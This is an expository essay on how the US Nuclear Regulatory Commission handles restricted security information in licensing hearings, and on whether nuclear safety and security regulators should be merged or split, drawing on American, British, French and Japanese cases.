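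After Fukushima, the American nuclear industry adopted a strategy called FLEX, under which plants keep portable pumps, generators, batteries and hoses in protected places on and off the site and train staff to use them. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016) could describe these preparations publicly even though the 2002 order was still restricted. FLEX is meant for natural disasters and B.5.b for attacks, but much of their equipment is similar. The NRC could probably have told foreign operators in 2002 to prepare for a long blackout without revealing how it expected terrorists to cause one.

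The fire service at Erwin needed to know that the plant had spilled enriched uranium, that the spill had nearly caused a chain reaction, and what to do if one occurred. It did not need the design of the Navy's fuel or the guards' schedule. The NRC could have blacked out only those details in 2006, as it decided to do in 2007. Blacking out details takes staff time, and a reviewer may miss something or remove too much, but leaving a fire crew unprepared is much worse.

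Sometimes just disclosing that a hazard exists would help an attacker, as when an airport's scanners cannot detect a certain kind of explosive. The regulator should then share enough information for others to fix the problem or reduce the harm, including the airport, the airlines and the scanner's manufacturer. Similarly, an AI developer whose model does badly on a government's secret benchmark needs enough information to address the problem, even if it can't see the questions. The regulator should also set a date for reconsidering the secrecy, because the people who would object don't know that anything is being withheld. At Erwin, the annual report to Congress happened to prompt that reconsideration 14 months after the spill.

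## Restricted information and the public in nuclear licensing hearings

People who live near an American nuclear plant can challenge its licence at a hearing. The people of Erwin lost that chance in 2007 because of secrecy. Challengers who get a hearing also face secrecy if they want to argue about security, since the evidence may include the number of guards, the attackers they must stop and the plant's weak points. The NRC can let a few outsiders read that evidence in private or ask everybody to trust its staff. At the Catawba plant in South Carolina, it let a lawyer and an expert read some of the evidence and take part in a closed hearing. It refused to do the same at Diablo Canyon in California, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2011.

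### How a hearing works

Under the Atomic Energy Act, people can request a hearing on a licensing decision that may affect their interests. Neighbours of a plant can usually show such an interest. When the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League challenged a licence change at the Catawba plant in 2003, it submitted statements from members who lived within 50 miles of Catawba or its sister plant, McGuire, most of them within 20 miles.

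Challengers must also submit at least one "contention", a specific claim that the application or the NRC's review of it fails to meet a legal requirement. According to *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (Curran and Spielberg, 2004), a contention must raise a genuine dispute with the applicant over a fact or point of law that matters to the decision. Diane Curran, a Washington lawyer, represented the challengers at both Catawba and Diablo Canyon.

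A licensing board of three NRC judges normally decides which contentions to admit, then hears evidence on them from the challengers, the company and the NRC's staff. At Catawba, the board first considered 17 non-security contentions, according to its ruling. It admitted three, some of which combined several contentions. The Commission, the group of up to five people who head the NRC, can review a board's decision or take over a case. The losing side can then go to a federal appeals court.

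### Who can read Safeguards Information

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC restrict unclassified details of how a plant protects its nuclear material and where it keeps equipment vital to safety. To read this Safeguards Information, a person must be trustworthy and have a "need to know".

A security clearance can establish trust, but need to know is harder to show because NRC rules require that the person's duties make access necessary. In *Memorandum and Order* (2004), a ruling in the Catawba case, the Commission accepted that taking part in a hearing could count as such a duty, but it interpreted "necessary" strictly. Challengers could have a document only if it was indispensable, not just because it was relevant or gave useful background.

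The NRC staff make the first decision on whether a challenger needs a document. A board can overrule them, but the Commission told boards to give the staff's judgement considerable weight and to release as little as possible, even if that means only part of a document. This role is awkward because the staff also argue in the hearing, and in both of these cases they argued against the challengers.

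Once a challenger's lawyer and expert pass both tests, the board issues a protective order, and the lawyer and expert sign promises not to disclose what they read. The board discusses the material in closed sessions. The chair began one such session by asking each side's lawyers to explain why everyone else they had brought needed to know the information, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript. The board seals its decision and later publishes a version with the sensitive passages blacked out.

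The NRC has a separate procedure for sensitive documents that are not Safeguards Information. In April, the NRC (2026) explained how challengers could see such documents while preparing contentions about proposed licence changes at Catawba and three other plants.

### The 2006 ruling on terrorism

In late 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner of Diablo Canyon, applied to store used reactor fuel there in large steel and concrete casks. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, wanted the NRC to consider the effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of a decision before making it, and to write a full environmental impact statement if those effects could be significant.

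The Commission refused in 2003, for four reasons:

1. Licensing the casks would not be the legal cause of an attack.
2. Nobody could calculate how likely an attack was.
3. The group was asking for a worst-case analysis, which NEPA does not require.
4. NEPA's public procedures were no place to discuss sensitive information.

On the first point, the NRC argued that a terrorist's decision to attack came between the licence and the harm. Curran and Spielberg answered that a punctured cask releases the same amount of radioactive material whether or not somebody punctured it on purpose. The NRC already considered accidents caused by earthquakes and operators' mistakes, even though a licence doesn't cause those either. They also cited a California case in which a bulldozer's owners were liable for damage done by strangers who took it for a joyride.

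In June 2006 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected all four reasons. The NRC had undertaken a "top to bottom" review of security because of terrorism, and the judges found this hard to reconcile with the agency's claim that an attack was too remote to consider. They accepted that secrecy might require changes to NEPA's usual procedures, but not that it excused the NRC from following NEPA. They reasoned that the public could still contribute information even if it could not see the results.

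The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The NRC then followed the ruling at Diablo Canyon but maintained that NEPA did not require such reviews.

### An assessment with hidden sources

In a 2007 supplement to their environmental assessment, the NRC staff concluded that even the most severe plausible attack would give the nearest resident, about a mile and a half away, a radiation dose of less than 5 rem, the yearly limit for nuclear workers. The company's experts said such a dose would raise a person's risk of cancer by about 0.2%, when roughly 20% of people die of cancer anyway. The staff therefore saw no need for a full impact statement.

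The staff said they had considered a large aircraft crash and ground assaults, but would not describe the attacks in detail or say how much radioactive material each would release. The draft named none of the security studies it relied on. The final version listed 11, and the staff later added six more.

Mothers for Peace's own expert report described attackers piercing a cask and setting fire to the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel. According to *Initial Brief for Petitioner* (Curran, Spielberg and Fraser, 2009), the smoke could make about 7,500 square kilometres uninhabitable. The group could publicly dispute how the staff had modelled the spread of radioactive material, but the damage an attack would do to the cask mattered more, and that information was secret.

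The Commission ordered the staff to list the documents they were withholding and release whatever they could. One of these was a 2004 policy memo. As Curran and colleagues describe it, the memo let the staff ignore attacks on certain other nuclear facilities if the attacks would not kill people. The staff admitted that they had referred to its criteria when choosing assumptions for the dose calculation. The group inferred that the staff had left out attacks whose main effect would be to contaminate land. The staff denied this and said they had selected attacks by how credible they were. Outsiders could not check this because the selection was still secret.

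### The arguments over a closed hearing

The group had asked for a closed hearing from the start. Its lawyer and one of its experts already held security clearances. Curran and colleagues argued as follows:

1. NEPA requires the NRC to consider environmental effects as fully as possible when it makes a decision.
2. The NRC's process for deciding on a licence includes a hearing, which the Atomic Energy Act guarantees to affected people who raise a proper contention.
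3. NEPA's exception for secret information limits what the NRC must publish, but not what it must consider.
4. The secrecy laws forbid unauthorised disclosure, and the NRC can authorise disclosure to cleared people under a protective order.
5. The NRC therefore had to hold a closed hearing.

Three of the four commissioners disagreed. Their argument, in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2008), went roughly like this:

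1. NEPA lets an agency withhold anything that is exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act.
2. This specific rule prevails over general provisions in the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's own regulations.
3. A hearing on possible attacks would mean disclosing a great deal of classified and Safeguards Information.
4. The risk of disclosing it, even under a protective order, outweighed the benefit, because the commissioners had read the secret documents themselves and found the staff's choice of attacks reasonable.
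5. The NRC could therefore refuse a closed hearing.

The main disagreement was whether a challenger with a clearance counts as "the public". Both sides relied on a 1981 Supreme Court case about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. The Court ruled that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental impact statement, because doing so would reveal whether weapons were there. Mothers for Peace argued that the ruling protected secrets only from the public at large, and that nobody was hiding the existence of the casks at Diablo Canyon. The majority thought the ruling also allowed documents to be withheld from the group.

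The fourth commissioner, Gregory Jaczko, wanted cleared representatives of each side to meet in private and settle whether the staff's analysis covered the group's fire scenario. At a public session, he had asked the staff a technical question about such a fire. They first replied that the answer was Safeguards Information, then admitted that they could not answer without hiring a contractor. Jaczko also doubted that the commissioners' own reading was a good substitute for a hearing. The commissioners had set up no process for reading the material together, and he knew of no discussion among them about what they had found.

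### The 2011 ruling

The Ninth Circuit sided with the NRC in February 2011. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2011) wrote for the court that the Navy case didn't distinguish between the general public and the parties to a hearing. NEPA doesn't require hearings, and the Atomic Energy Act doesn't specify how the NRC must run them. The NRC could therefore choose whether to hold a closed hearing, and the court accepted its reasons for refusing.

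Judge Thomas acknowledged that the NRC might have suitable procedures and that the group's lawyer and expert might have the right clearances. Thomas also questioned the NRC's claim that examining other attack scenarios would be impracticable. But the court accepted that NRC staff had considered the zirconium fire, because they had told the Commission that they knew about it and that it did not change their conclusion.

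The ruling settled what the law required, but a closed hearing could still have been useful. Jaczko had the better argument on this point, because the dispute over the fire was narrow and technical and two people with clearances were ready to discuss it. The majority replied that earlier closed hearings had examined whether a plant met the NRC's security rules, which nobody was disputing in this case. That issue was absent only because the NRC had refused to hear it when the group tried to raise it in 2002.

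### Two cases in which outsiders got in

One of those earlier hearings was about Diablo Canyon itself. In 1977 an NRC appeal board let challengers seek access to the plant's security plan under protective conditions. Boards could release parts of a plan or an edited version, but only to representatives who were both cleared and qualified. The dispute continued into the early 1980s, and the 2008 majority counted it among the "very few" cases in which the NRC had shown classified information to challengers. The NRC later licensed the plant, but that does not show whether the challengers improved the security plan.

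The Catawba case left a much fuller public record. In 2003 Duke Energy, the plant's owner, asked to load four test fuel assemblies containing plutonium from surplus nuclear weapons into a reactor that holds 193. Thieves could use the plutonium in fresh fuel to make a bomb, so the NRC's strictest rules against theft applied until the fuel had been in the reactor. Duke asked for exemptions from some of these rules, including those on barriers, searches and the armed response team.

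Curran and Edwin Lyman represented the Blue Ridge League. Lyman was a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group. Both held a low-level "L" clearance, which was still more than access to Safeguards Information requires. The table shows what they could see or attend.

| Restricted material or meeting | Access for Curran and Lyman |
|---|---|
| Duke's security plan for the plutonium fuel | Yes, from December 2003 |
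| The NRC's 2003 security orders, including the tougher design basis threat | The board said yes, but the Commission overruled it |
| A closed meeting between Duke and the NRC staff | The board said yes, but the staff cancelled the meeting and the Commission overruled the board |
| The closed hearing in January 2005 | Yes, and Lyman submitted written testimony |

The League wanted the 2003 orders because Duke was asking to depart from a standard, and without knowing that standard the League would have to rely on a "sheer guess". The Commission replied in 2004 that the case was only about the extra protection for the plutonium fuel. It said the League had Duke's plan for that protection and could assume that the rest of the plant met the rules. In July, the Commission issued a further *Memorandum and Order* (2004) declining to reconsider. Curran complained that the NRC had "tied one hand behind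 our backs", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure*.

The League's objection was strong, because the public text of the design basis threat leaves out the number of attackers and their exact weapons.

Deciding what the League could see took a lot of work. The NRC's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005), in which the board ruled on security, lists about 20 earlier rulings on sensitive information and related disputes, along with six orders from the Commission. The League won some of these and lost others. The board had a security adviser, who helped it word its rulings so that they did not reveal sensitive information.

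### Did the outsiders change anything?

The League lost on the main question when the board approved Duke's request in March 2005. But it won an argument about how to read the design basis threat for theft, which describes a small group able to operate as "two or more teams". Duke and the NRC staff thought preparing for two teams was enough. The League argued for at least three, and the board agreed that Duke had to prepare for attackers who could split into more than two.

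The board also set four conditions. Before the fuel arrived, Duke had to hold exercises, including mock attacks, to show that it could prevent a theft. It had to tighten a security procedure for everyone, including guards, and keep part of the site under continuous watch until the fuel was in the reactor. It also had to complete the procedures identified as necessary during the hearing, such as how to work with the local police.

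Nobody had appealed the decision, but the Commission reviewed it on its own initiative and disapproved all four conditions in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005). It thought the board had overestimated how attractive the fuel would be to terrorists. It also said that the board had not needed to interpret the design basis threat, and that future boards should refer such questions to the Commission.

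By then, Duke had already complied with the conditions, so the League had brought about some extra precautions at one plant but no lasting rule. The NRC staff had issued the licence change a week before the board ruled. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (2005) called this unlawful, but the Commission treated the complaint as moot once the board had decided.

The closed hearing also tested two attack scenarios that the League had put forward, and the Commission concluded from the evidence that Duke's guards could defeat both. Mothers for Peace never got such an answer about its fire scenario. If the scenario was wrong, the group's own expert could have learned why in a closed hearing.

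### What the public still could not learn

In a closed hearing, an expert can question the company and the regulator on behalf of a plant's neighbours, but the neighbours themselves cannot understand the result. Under the first condition in the public version of the Catawba decision, Duke must require something of "all persons, including all security officers", but the rest of the requirement is blacked out. A League member living 15 miles from the plant could not find out what it was, and the League's lawyer was not allowed to explain it.

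That member still has to trust somebody. Trusting an expert who works for their side is better than trusting only the staff who approved the plan, but the expert cannot publish the reasoning for others to check. An outside biologist cleared to read the restricted part of an AI misuse argument would be in the same position as that expert. She might find a mistake that the developer and the government had both missed, but other biologists could not tell whether she was right.

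Releasing edited documents informs the public better than a closed hearing does, but it gives experts less to examine. The 2004 memo in the Diablo Canyon case gave the public some idea of how the staff thought, but it didn't let an expert examine the attacks they had chosen. A regulator can hold a closed hearing and also release edited documents, as the NRC did at Catawba when it published an edited decision after the hearing.

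### The NRC's reasons for caution

The NRC had good reasons to be careful. An appeal cannot undo a mistaken disclosure. The documents the League wanted also covered much of the NRC's security work since 2001, and the staff warned that they were relevant to every operating nuclear plant in the country. A leak in a case about four fuel assemblies could have helped someone planning an attack elsewhere.

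The Commission also argued that the risk of an accidental leak grows in proportion to the number of people who have the information, even if all of them have clearances and try to follow the rules. If 500 people already know a secret, adding one lawyer and one expert raises the risk by only 0.4%, but clearing two people for the challengers at each of 50 plants raises it by 20%. The argument is therefore a weak reason to refuse one request but a stronger reason not to grant them all.

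The NRC had also shared such information more widely when it wanted advice. Before it toughened the design basis threat in 2003, it asked the nuclear industry and federal, state and local agencies for comments. The companies that would have to pay for stronger defences could influence a standard that people living near the plants could not see.

### Aviation's rule for lawsuits

The TSA has a similar category called Sensitive Security Information. It restricts unclassified information, such as an airline's security programme, whose release would harm transportation security. In the Department of Homeland Security's funding law for 2007, Congress allowed parties to civil cases in federal district court, and their lawyers, to see this information if they show that they substantially need it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. The judge must issue a protective order, and the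 government checks the person for a criminal record and links to terrorism. The government can still block access by showing a risk of harm to the nation.

The aviation test, "substantial need", sounds easier to meet than the NRC's "indispensable", and a judge who works for neither side applies it. At the NRC, the Commission makes the agency's final decision and also directs the staff who want to withhold the document. But the aviation rule helps only people who already have a lawsuit, often because something has gone wrong. It would not have given airline passengers a hearing on the laptop ban before the TSA imposed it, whereas neighbours of a nuclear plant can ask for a hearing when its owner wants to change the licence.

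## Merged and split nuclear regulators compared

At Catawba, the NRC judged both whether the reactor could run safely on plutonium fuel and whether thieves could steal that fuel. In France, two different bodies would have made those judgements. Most of the countries compared here have a merged regulator. Governments usually created one to separate regulators from the people promoting nuclear power, or to spare operators from dealing with several offices, and rarely because safety and security measures were interfering with each other.

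### Who regulates what

The table is current as of late 2026. The nuclear safeguards column lists the national body that accounts for nuclear material and deals with international inspectors.

| | Safety | Security | National role in nuclear safeguards | Since | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NRC | NRC | NRC and Department of Energy | 1975 | To separate regulation from promotion |
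| Canada | Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Same | Same | 2000 | To replace a law from 1946 |
| UK, civil | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | ONR | ONR | In stages from 2007 | Consistency, and fewer bodies for operators to deal with |
| Japan | Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) | NRA | NRA | 2012, nuclear safeguards from 2013 | Independence after Fukushima |
| France | Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) | Official in the ministry responsible for energy | The same ministry | ASNR since 2025, but the split is older | The law treats security as a defence matter |
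| UK, defence | Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator | Defence Nuclear Security Regulator | Not applicable | Safety regulator's parent body set up in 2015 | Military needs and national security |

A merged regulator writes the security rules and checks that operators follow them, but it doesn't gather intelligence on terrorists or retake a plant from them. The IAEA safety group pointed out in 2010 that such a regulator may still depend on specialised agencies for intelligence and on the police or armed forces to fight attackers. Its safety staff therefore still have to work with other agencies when the danger is an attack.

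The table also hides divisions inside each body, such as the NRC's separate security office.

### Britain merged in stages

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regulated safety at Britain's civil nuclear sites. Until 2007 the Office for Civil Nuclear Security and the UK Safeguards Office belonged to the trade department, which was also responsible for energy policy. The government then began moving both into the HSE. A later UK government policy brief describes the aims as more consistent regulation and fewer interfaces for operators.

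In February 2011 ministers announced that a new body, ONR, would absorb all three units and the transport department's radioactive materials team, according to SHP Online's *New regulatory body for nuclear industry*. ONR started as an agency of the HSE. The Energy Act 2013 turned it into a separate body, partly because civil service rules made it hard to attract and keep staff, according to a UK government impact assessment. After Britain left Euratom, the European nuclear community, ONR also took over nuclear safeguards inspections from the European Commission.

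These mergers did not end complaints about overlap. In 2025 the government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton how to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without making them less safe. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reported that a single defence project could face as many as six regulators. At Winfrith, a disused reactor site, contractors had been removing asbestos for four years when a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of their approved work plan. The site operator then had to get an asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. The 12-month delay cost about £8.5 million, and the extra licence did not change how anyone did the work.

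Fingleton also found inconsistency within individual regulators. Inspectors could focus on a minor detail without considering its effect on the whole project, and too few of these problems reached senior staff. Merging two regulators would not fix this, and senior staff might then miss more problems.

The Fingleton review's terms of reference excluded nuclear security and safeguards. Its two case studies on regulatory structure concern asbestos and decommissioning, so they provide no direct evidence on whether joining safety with security has worked. The review still proposed a five-member Commission for Nuclear Regulation with authority over safety, security, safeguards, environmental protection, planning and defence. It included security, arguing that any field left out could still hold up a project. This argument is about delay, and a commission could speed up decisions without improving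 protection.

The review also called for "one regulator per hazard type or regulatory function", as far as possible. Safety and security involve the same hazard, a release of radioactive material, which favours one regulator, but assessing pipes and assessing attackers are different functions, which could justify two.

### An arbiter above the regulators

The proposed commission would leave the existing regulators in place and settle the matters they could not. This is a third option besides merging and splitting. US aviation law similarly lets the Secretary of Transportation settle airworthiness disputes between the FAA and the TSA.

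The commission might not be fully independent. Under Fingleton's plan, its president would be the chief nuclear inspector, who also runs ONR, and ONR would be a party to many of the disputes. A deputy chief nuclear inspector would preside when the president had a conflict of interest, but a deputy might find it hard to rule against the chief. The other members would be independent, and the prime minister would appoint them.

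In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government agreed to create a commission to resolve issues on which regulators cannot agree. The commission needs legislation. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* and an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood discuss the government's announced bill. In the meantime, ONR has been supposed to act as the single point of contact on large projects that involve several regulators since March 2026. By September it had set up a Lead Nuclear Regulator Group to settle problems earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

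An earlier group suggests that such coordination works when the members already agree on what matters most. In 2014 six organisations responsible for Sellafield, Britain's most hazardous nuclear site, began sending senior people to meet every three months and remove obstacles to cleaning it up. Fingleton credits the group with progress, including the removal of old fuel from a storage pond. Similar groups at other sites did less well, perhaps because nobody there felt the same urgency. A safety regulator and a security regulator arguing about a locked door may also lack a shared priority.

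### Merging the defence safety regulator

The government also plans to merge the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, with ONR. The defence regulator oversees submarine reactors and nuclear weapons work. It relies heavily on contractors and has no legal powers of its own, whereas ONR can prosecute. On sites that both regulate, operators may have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same equipment. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* that the government planned to take a first step by autumn 2026 and complete the merger by the end of 2028.

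This merger would join two safety regulators. Fingleton only suggested that the government consider moving the Defence Nuclear Security Regulator into ONR too. If it stays in the Ministry of Defence, ONR, a public body, will oversee safety at defence sites while a regulator in the ministry oversees their security. Two regulators within the ministry now do this work, and after the reform their officials would no longer share a minister.

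The merged body would also keep an internal barrier. The government promises a "firewall" for critical national security. Fingleton wanted information vital to allied countries' defence kept away from civil oversight, and wanted the ministry to keep protecting sensitive information as it does now. An ONR earthquake specialist could help assess a submarine dock, but only after someone had decided which information she could see. The main benefit would be a larger pool of experts who already hold clearances, which may matter more to a small regulator than a simpler organisational structure.

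### France kept security in a ministry

France's safety regulator became an independent authority in 2006. On 1 January 2025 it merged with IRSN, the public institute that had done much of its technical assessment, to form ASNR. Security remained with the minister responsible for energy, who oversees the protection of civil nuclear material and plants under the French defence code. A senior official for defence and security in the ministry runs this work, which includes authorising companies to hold nuclear material and inspecting how they guard it.

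The split between safety and security regulation was never complete. The safety authority was already responsible for protecting many of the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry against theft. IRSN advised the ministry on security and the safety authority on safety, so the two regulators shared a source of expertise despite having separate leadership. In 2025, IRSN merged with the safety authority. Such a reform can strengthen one regulator by absorbing the shared experts but weaken its link with the other, unless someone replaces that link.

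In late 2017 Greenpeace activists got into the French nuclear plants at Cattenom and Cruas to show that buildings holding spent fuel were vulnerable. The National Assembly then opened an inquiry into nuclear safety and security, with Barbara Pompili as its rapporteur. Its 2018 report proposed extending the safety authority's powers to security. After secrecy had prevented the inquiry from getting answers to some of its questions, the report also proposed giving a small group of members of parliament access to classified information about civil nuclear power. Parliament did not transfer security in the law that created ASNR, though that would have been a natural opportunity.

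The break-ins at French plants are poor evidence against France's split regulators. In 2012 Greenpeace activists also got into two nuclear plants in Sweden, which has a merged regulator. Activists choose plants for publicity and usually don't carry weapons, so their success doesn't show how well either country would stop an armed attack.

There are better arguments on both sides. A ministry official can deal directly with the police and intelligence services and can receive secrets that an independent authority might struggle to get. The safety authority can publish most of what it does without checking each document for security information. But the ministry is also responsible for energy policy, and the IAEA safety group wanted both safety and security regulators to be independent of government bodies that promote nuclear power. If building a stronger fence would close a plant for a month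 in winter, the same minister has reasons to want both the fence and the electricity that would be lost.

Britain has avoided this conflict by accident. ONR's parent department is the Department for Work and Pensions because ONR grew out of the HSE. Many people told the Fingleton review that this arrangement was an anomaly that weakened accountability, but some worried that ONR would be less independent under a department that promotes nuclear technology. The review made no recommendation on the matter.

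### Japan's merger after Fukushima

In September 2012 Japan's government replaced NISA, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with the NRA, an independent body under the Ministry of the Environment. Five commissioners make the main decisions and a secretariat does most of the inspection and analysis. The NRA took on security as well as safety, and in April 2013 it took over nuclear safeguards from the science ministry. The police and coast guard still provide armed protection.

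The NRA had to decide whether TEPCO, the company that had run Fukushima Daiichi, was fit to operate its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on Japan's west coast. The commissioners had asked the company to write its promises to put safety first into the plant's binding safety rules. While they were considering those rules, a TEPCO employee who worked in the control room entered it using a colleague's identity card.

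| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September 2020 | The employee uses the colleague's card to enter the control room |
| 21 September 2020 | TEPCO tells NRA staff |
| 23 September 2020 | The commissioners endorse the safety rules, accepting TEPCO as fit to operate the plant |
| 30 October 2020 | The NRA formally approves the rules |
| 19 January 2021 | NRA staff tell the commissioners about the card |
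| 16 March 2021 | The NRA gives failures in the plant's intruder detectors its worst rating |
| 14 April 2021 | The NRA bans TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant |
| 27 December 2023 | The NRA lifts the ban |

NRA staff knew about the misused card two days before the commissioners endorsed the rules, but took 120 days to tell them. The staff and commissioners belonged to the same agency, so no law about sharing secrets between agencies prevented the staff from telling them sooner. The commissioners were also responsible for security as well as safety.

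It is hard to tell how much the delay mattered. The commissioners were deciding whether they could trust TEPCO's management, and the guards' letting an employee into a control room with a borrowed card was a reason to doubt it, even though he was less alarming than an intruder because he worked there. The commissioners could at least have postponed the decision and asked for an investigation. That might have uncovered sooner the more serious problem that intruder detectors had failed at more than a dozen places since early 2020, some for over 30 days, and that TEPCO had not put adequate substitutes in place.

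Kashiwazaki-Kariwa also shows an advantage of merging. Once the commissioners understood the problem, they used their own powers to keep the plant shut for more than two and a half years. They didn't have to persuade another agency that a security failure was serious enough to stop a reactor. In a country with split regulators, the security authority may also have the power to stop a reactor, depending on the law.

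The merged regulator was slow to pass on a warning but acted on it effectively. A split regulator might have been even slower to pass it on, because officials in a separate ministry would have had even less reason to think about TEPCO's application. It might instead have been faster if a formal duty to consult had required the commissioners to ask the security ministry about TEPCO before deciding. The NRA needed a similar internal rule requiring staff to report any open security findings before the commissioners judged an operator's fitness.

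### What the IAEA advises

The IAEA does not tell countries to have one regulator. In 2010, its safety group observed that many countries see advantages in a single body because it helps keep safety and security rules compatible. If a country has two regulators, the group considered it essential that they have a way to consult and coordinate, but it didn't specify what should happen if they still disagree.

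The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* (2021) summarises what participants said at a 2018 meeting in Vienna, attended by more than 120 people from 64 countries. The report states that it does not represent a consensus. Some countries intended to keep their existing arrangements.

Participants from countries with one regulator said they benefited from having safety and security staff write guidance together, inspect under a common plan and take part in each other's decisions. Others warned that staff can work in isolation even within a single regulator, and then make decisions without understanding how they affect the other field. The Japanese delay two years later closely fits this warning.

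The participants also raised problems that neither structure solves by itself:

- A regulator may set detailed rules for security but only general goals for safety. Operators then have to run two systems for similar purposes, even if one agency wrote both sets of rules.
- Small countries may not have enough people who understand both fields. Merging helps them share staff, but it does not create experts.
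- Some languages have only one word for safety and security, so a law may leave unclear which one it means.
- Security involves intelligence agencies, armed forces and several ministries. Some participants wanted a separate term, "regulatory nuclear security", for the part that a regulator actually handles.

The participants were firmer about emergencies. They thought one authority or one designated person who can take account of both safety and security should make the highest decisions. This makes sense however the regulators are organized, because staff in a control room under attack cannot wait for two agencies to negotiate. It is also a much smaller reform than a merger, since a government can name the person in advance and change nothing else.

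The joint report by the IAEA's safety and security advisers is also mainly about how institutions work together. In its announcement of the report, the IAEA mentions how responsibilities are allocated and coordinated, and an integrated culture among the national institutions responsible for each field, but states no preference for one institution or several.

### The argument for merging

Supporters of a merged regulator give many reasons, but their argument comes down to something like this:

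1. Safety and security measures affect each other often and seriously enough that regulators need to consider them together.
2. People in one organisation will notice and settle conflicts better than people in two.
3. A merged regulator will give both goals enough attention.
4. These benefits outweigh the cost of reorganising and the loss of a second, independent regulator.
5. Governments should therefore merge the two.

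The first premise is partly true. Locked doors have delayed people in emergencies, but the NRC found that they hardly changed the risk of a core melt. Operators also have to notice most conflicts between safety and security themselves, as US rules on plant changes require. Regulators need to consider the two together mainly when they write rules, approve a design or order many plants to install the same thing, because a mistake is then repeated at every site.

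The second premise probably holds in ordinary cases, because colleagues can talk informally, have the same boss, and can share documents without signing an agreement. But the Japanese case is a clear exception, and the NRC staff who encouraged anti-passback controls worked for the same agency as its reactor safety experts.

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a law review article about US government, Freeman and Rossi (2012) doubt that merging agencies is usually the best response to overlapping duties. A merger can turn a boundary between agencies into a boundary between departments that outsiders find harder to see. They discuss tools that leave the agencies separate, including duties to consult, written agreements, joint rules and coordination by the White House. These tools are cheaper and easier to reverse than a merger, but they can fail if nobody can enforce them,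 as the Secret Service's agreement with the FAA apparently did near Washington in 2025.

### Which goal would lose?

Research on agencies with several goals most directly challenges the third premise. Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that such agencies tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with their main task. Suppose a week of inspectors' time produces two findings whether it is spent on safety or security, but the regulator can publish the safety findings and must keep the security findings secret. If Congress or the newspapers judge the regulator by what they can see, its managers have an incentive to spend more time on safety, even if both kinds of finding prevent the same amount of harm.

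Security is also hard to measure because a plant that nobody has attacked looks the same whether its defences are good or bad, whereas a failed pump test shows up in the records. On this theory, a merged nuclear regulator with a long history of safety work would neglect security.

After an attack, the incentives could reverse. Politicians would ask about guards and fences, and a regulator might add barriers without looking hard enough at how they affected operators. The theory predicts that some goal will suffer, but applying it to a new case requires knowing which goal the agency's superiors are watching at the time.

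However, much of the research concerns goals that oppose each other, such as selling drilling rights and protecting the sea from oil. Safety and security at a nuclear plant share a purpose, and many measures serve both. A merged regulator therefore has less reason to sacrifice one goal than a regulator that must also promote the industry, although openness and secrecy still conflict.

Splitting safety and security between two regulators does not remove the need to choose between them either. Both regulators will ask for more money and stricter rules, and a minister or a parliament will have to decide. This can be an improvement if the minister hears both sides, but it can be worse if the minister has little time and does not understand the technical issues.

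The UK government plans to let ONR consider national security, climate change and economic growth in its work, which would give it more to balance. National security here seems to mean the country's strategic needs, such as its submarines and energy supply, so it could be a reason to approve a project faster. An inspector who wants more time to examine a plant's guard force might then have to weigh the plant's security against national security. Biber's argument applies more strongly to this change than to the original merger of safety and security.

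### Settling conflicts out of sight

Critics of merged regulators also worry that outsiders won't learn about conflicts between safety and security. With split regulators, one can publish evidence against the other's order, as the FAA did with its laptop fire tests. If one department of a merged regulator objects to another's plan, the regulator's head can settle the dispute in a meeting and publish only the result. The decision may be good, but outsiders cannot check which risk the regulator accepted.

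The NRC's record gives some evidence against this worry. After its 1980s review of security practices, it told operators about the unnecessary controls that its own staff had encouraged. A merged regulator can therefore examine itself in public if its leaders want to. A government can make this less dependent on the leaders by requiring the regulator to record disagreements between its safety and security staff and publish a summary without the sensitive details.

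Fingleton proposed something close to this for a different purpose. Regulators would appoint a member of staff from outside the team handling an important project to challenge overly cautious decisions, and the commission would consider the challenger's view if the matter reached it. The same official could also challenge a decision for not being cautious enough about attacks, or for letting security get in the way of safety. The review did not propose this because it focused on unnecessary delay.

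### Does the benefit outweigh the cost?

The best general evidence for the fourth premise is Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), which examines US regulators that also do other kinds of work. These regulators tended to perform worse than agencies with a single role. But separating the roles makes coordination harder, and coordination sometimes matters more, so Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always separate them. The book's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which collected oil revenue and regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Carrigan thinks the popular explanation, that the agency's conflicting roles caused its failure, is too simple.

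This evidence applies only loosely to nuclear regulators. Legislators may give several roles to agencies whose work is already difficult, and that difficulty would then explain part of the poor performance. Nuclear safety and security also have more in common than collecting revenue and preventing oil spills do.

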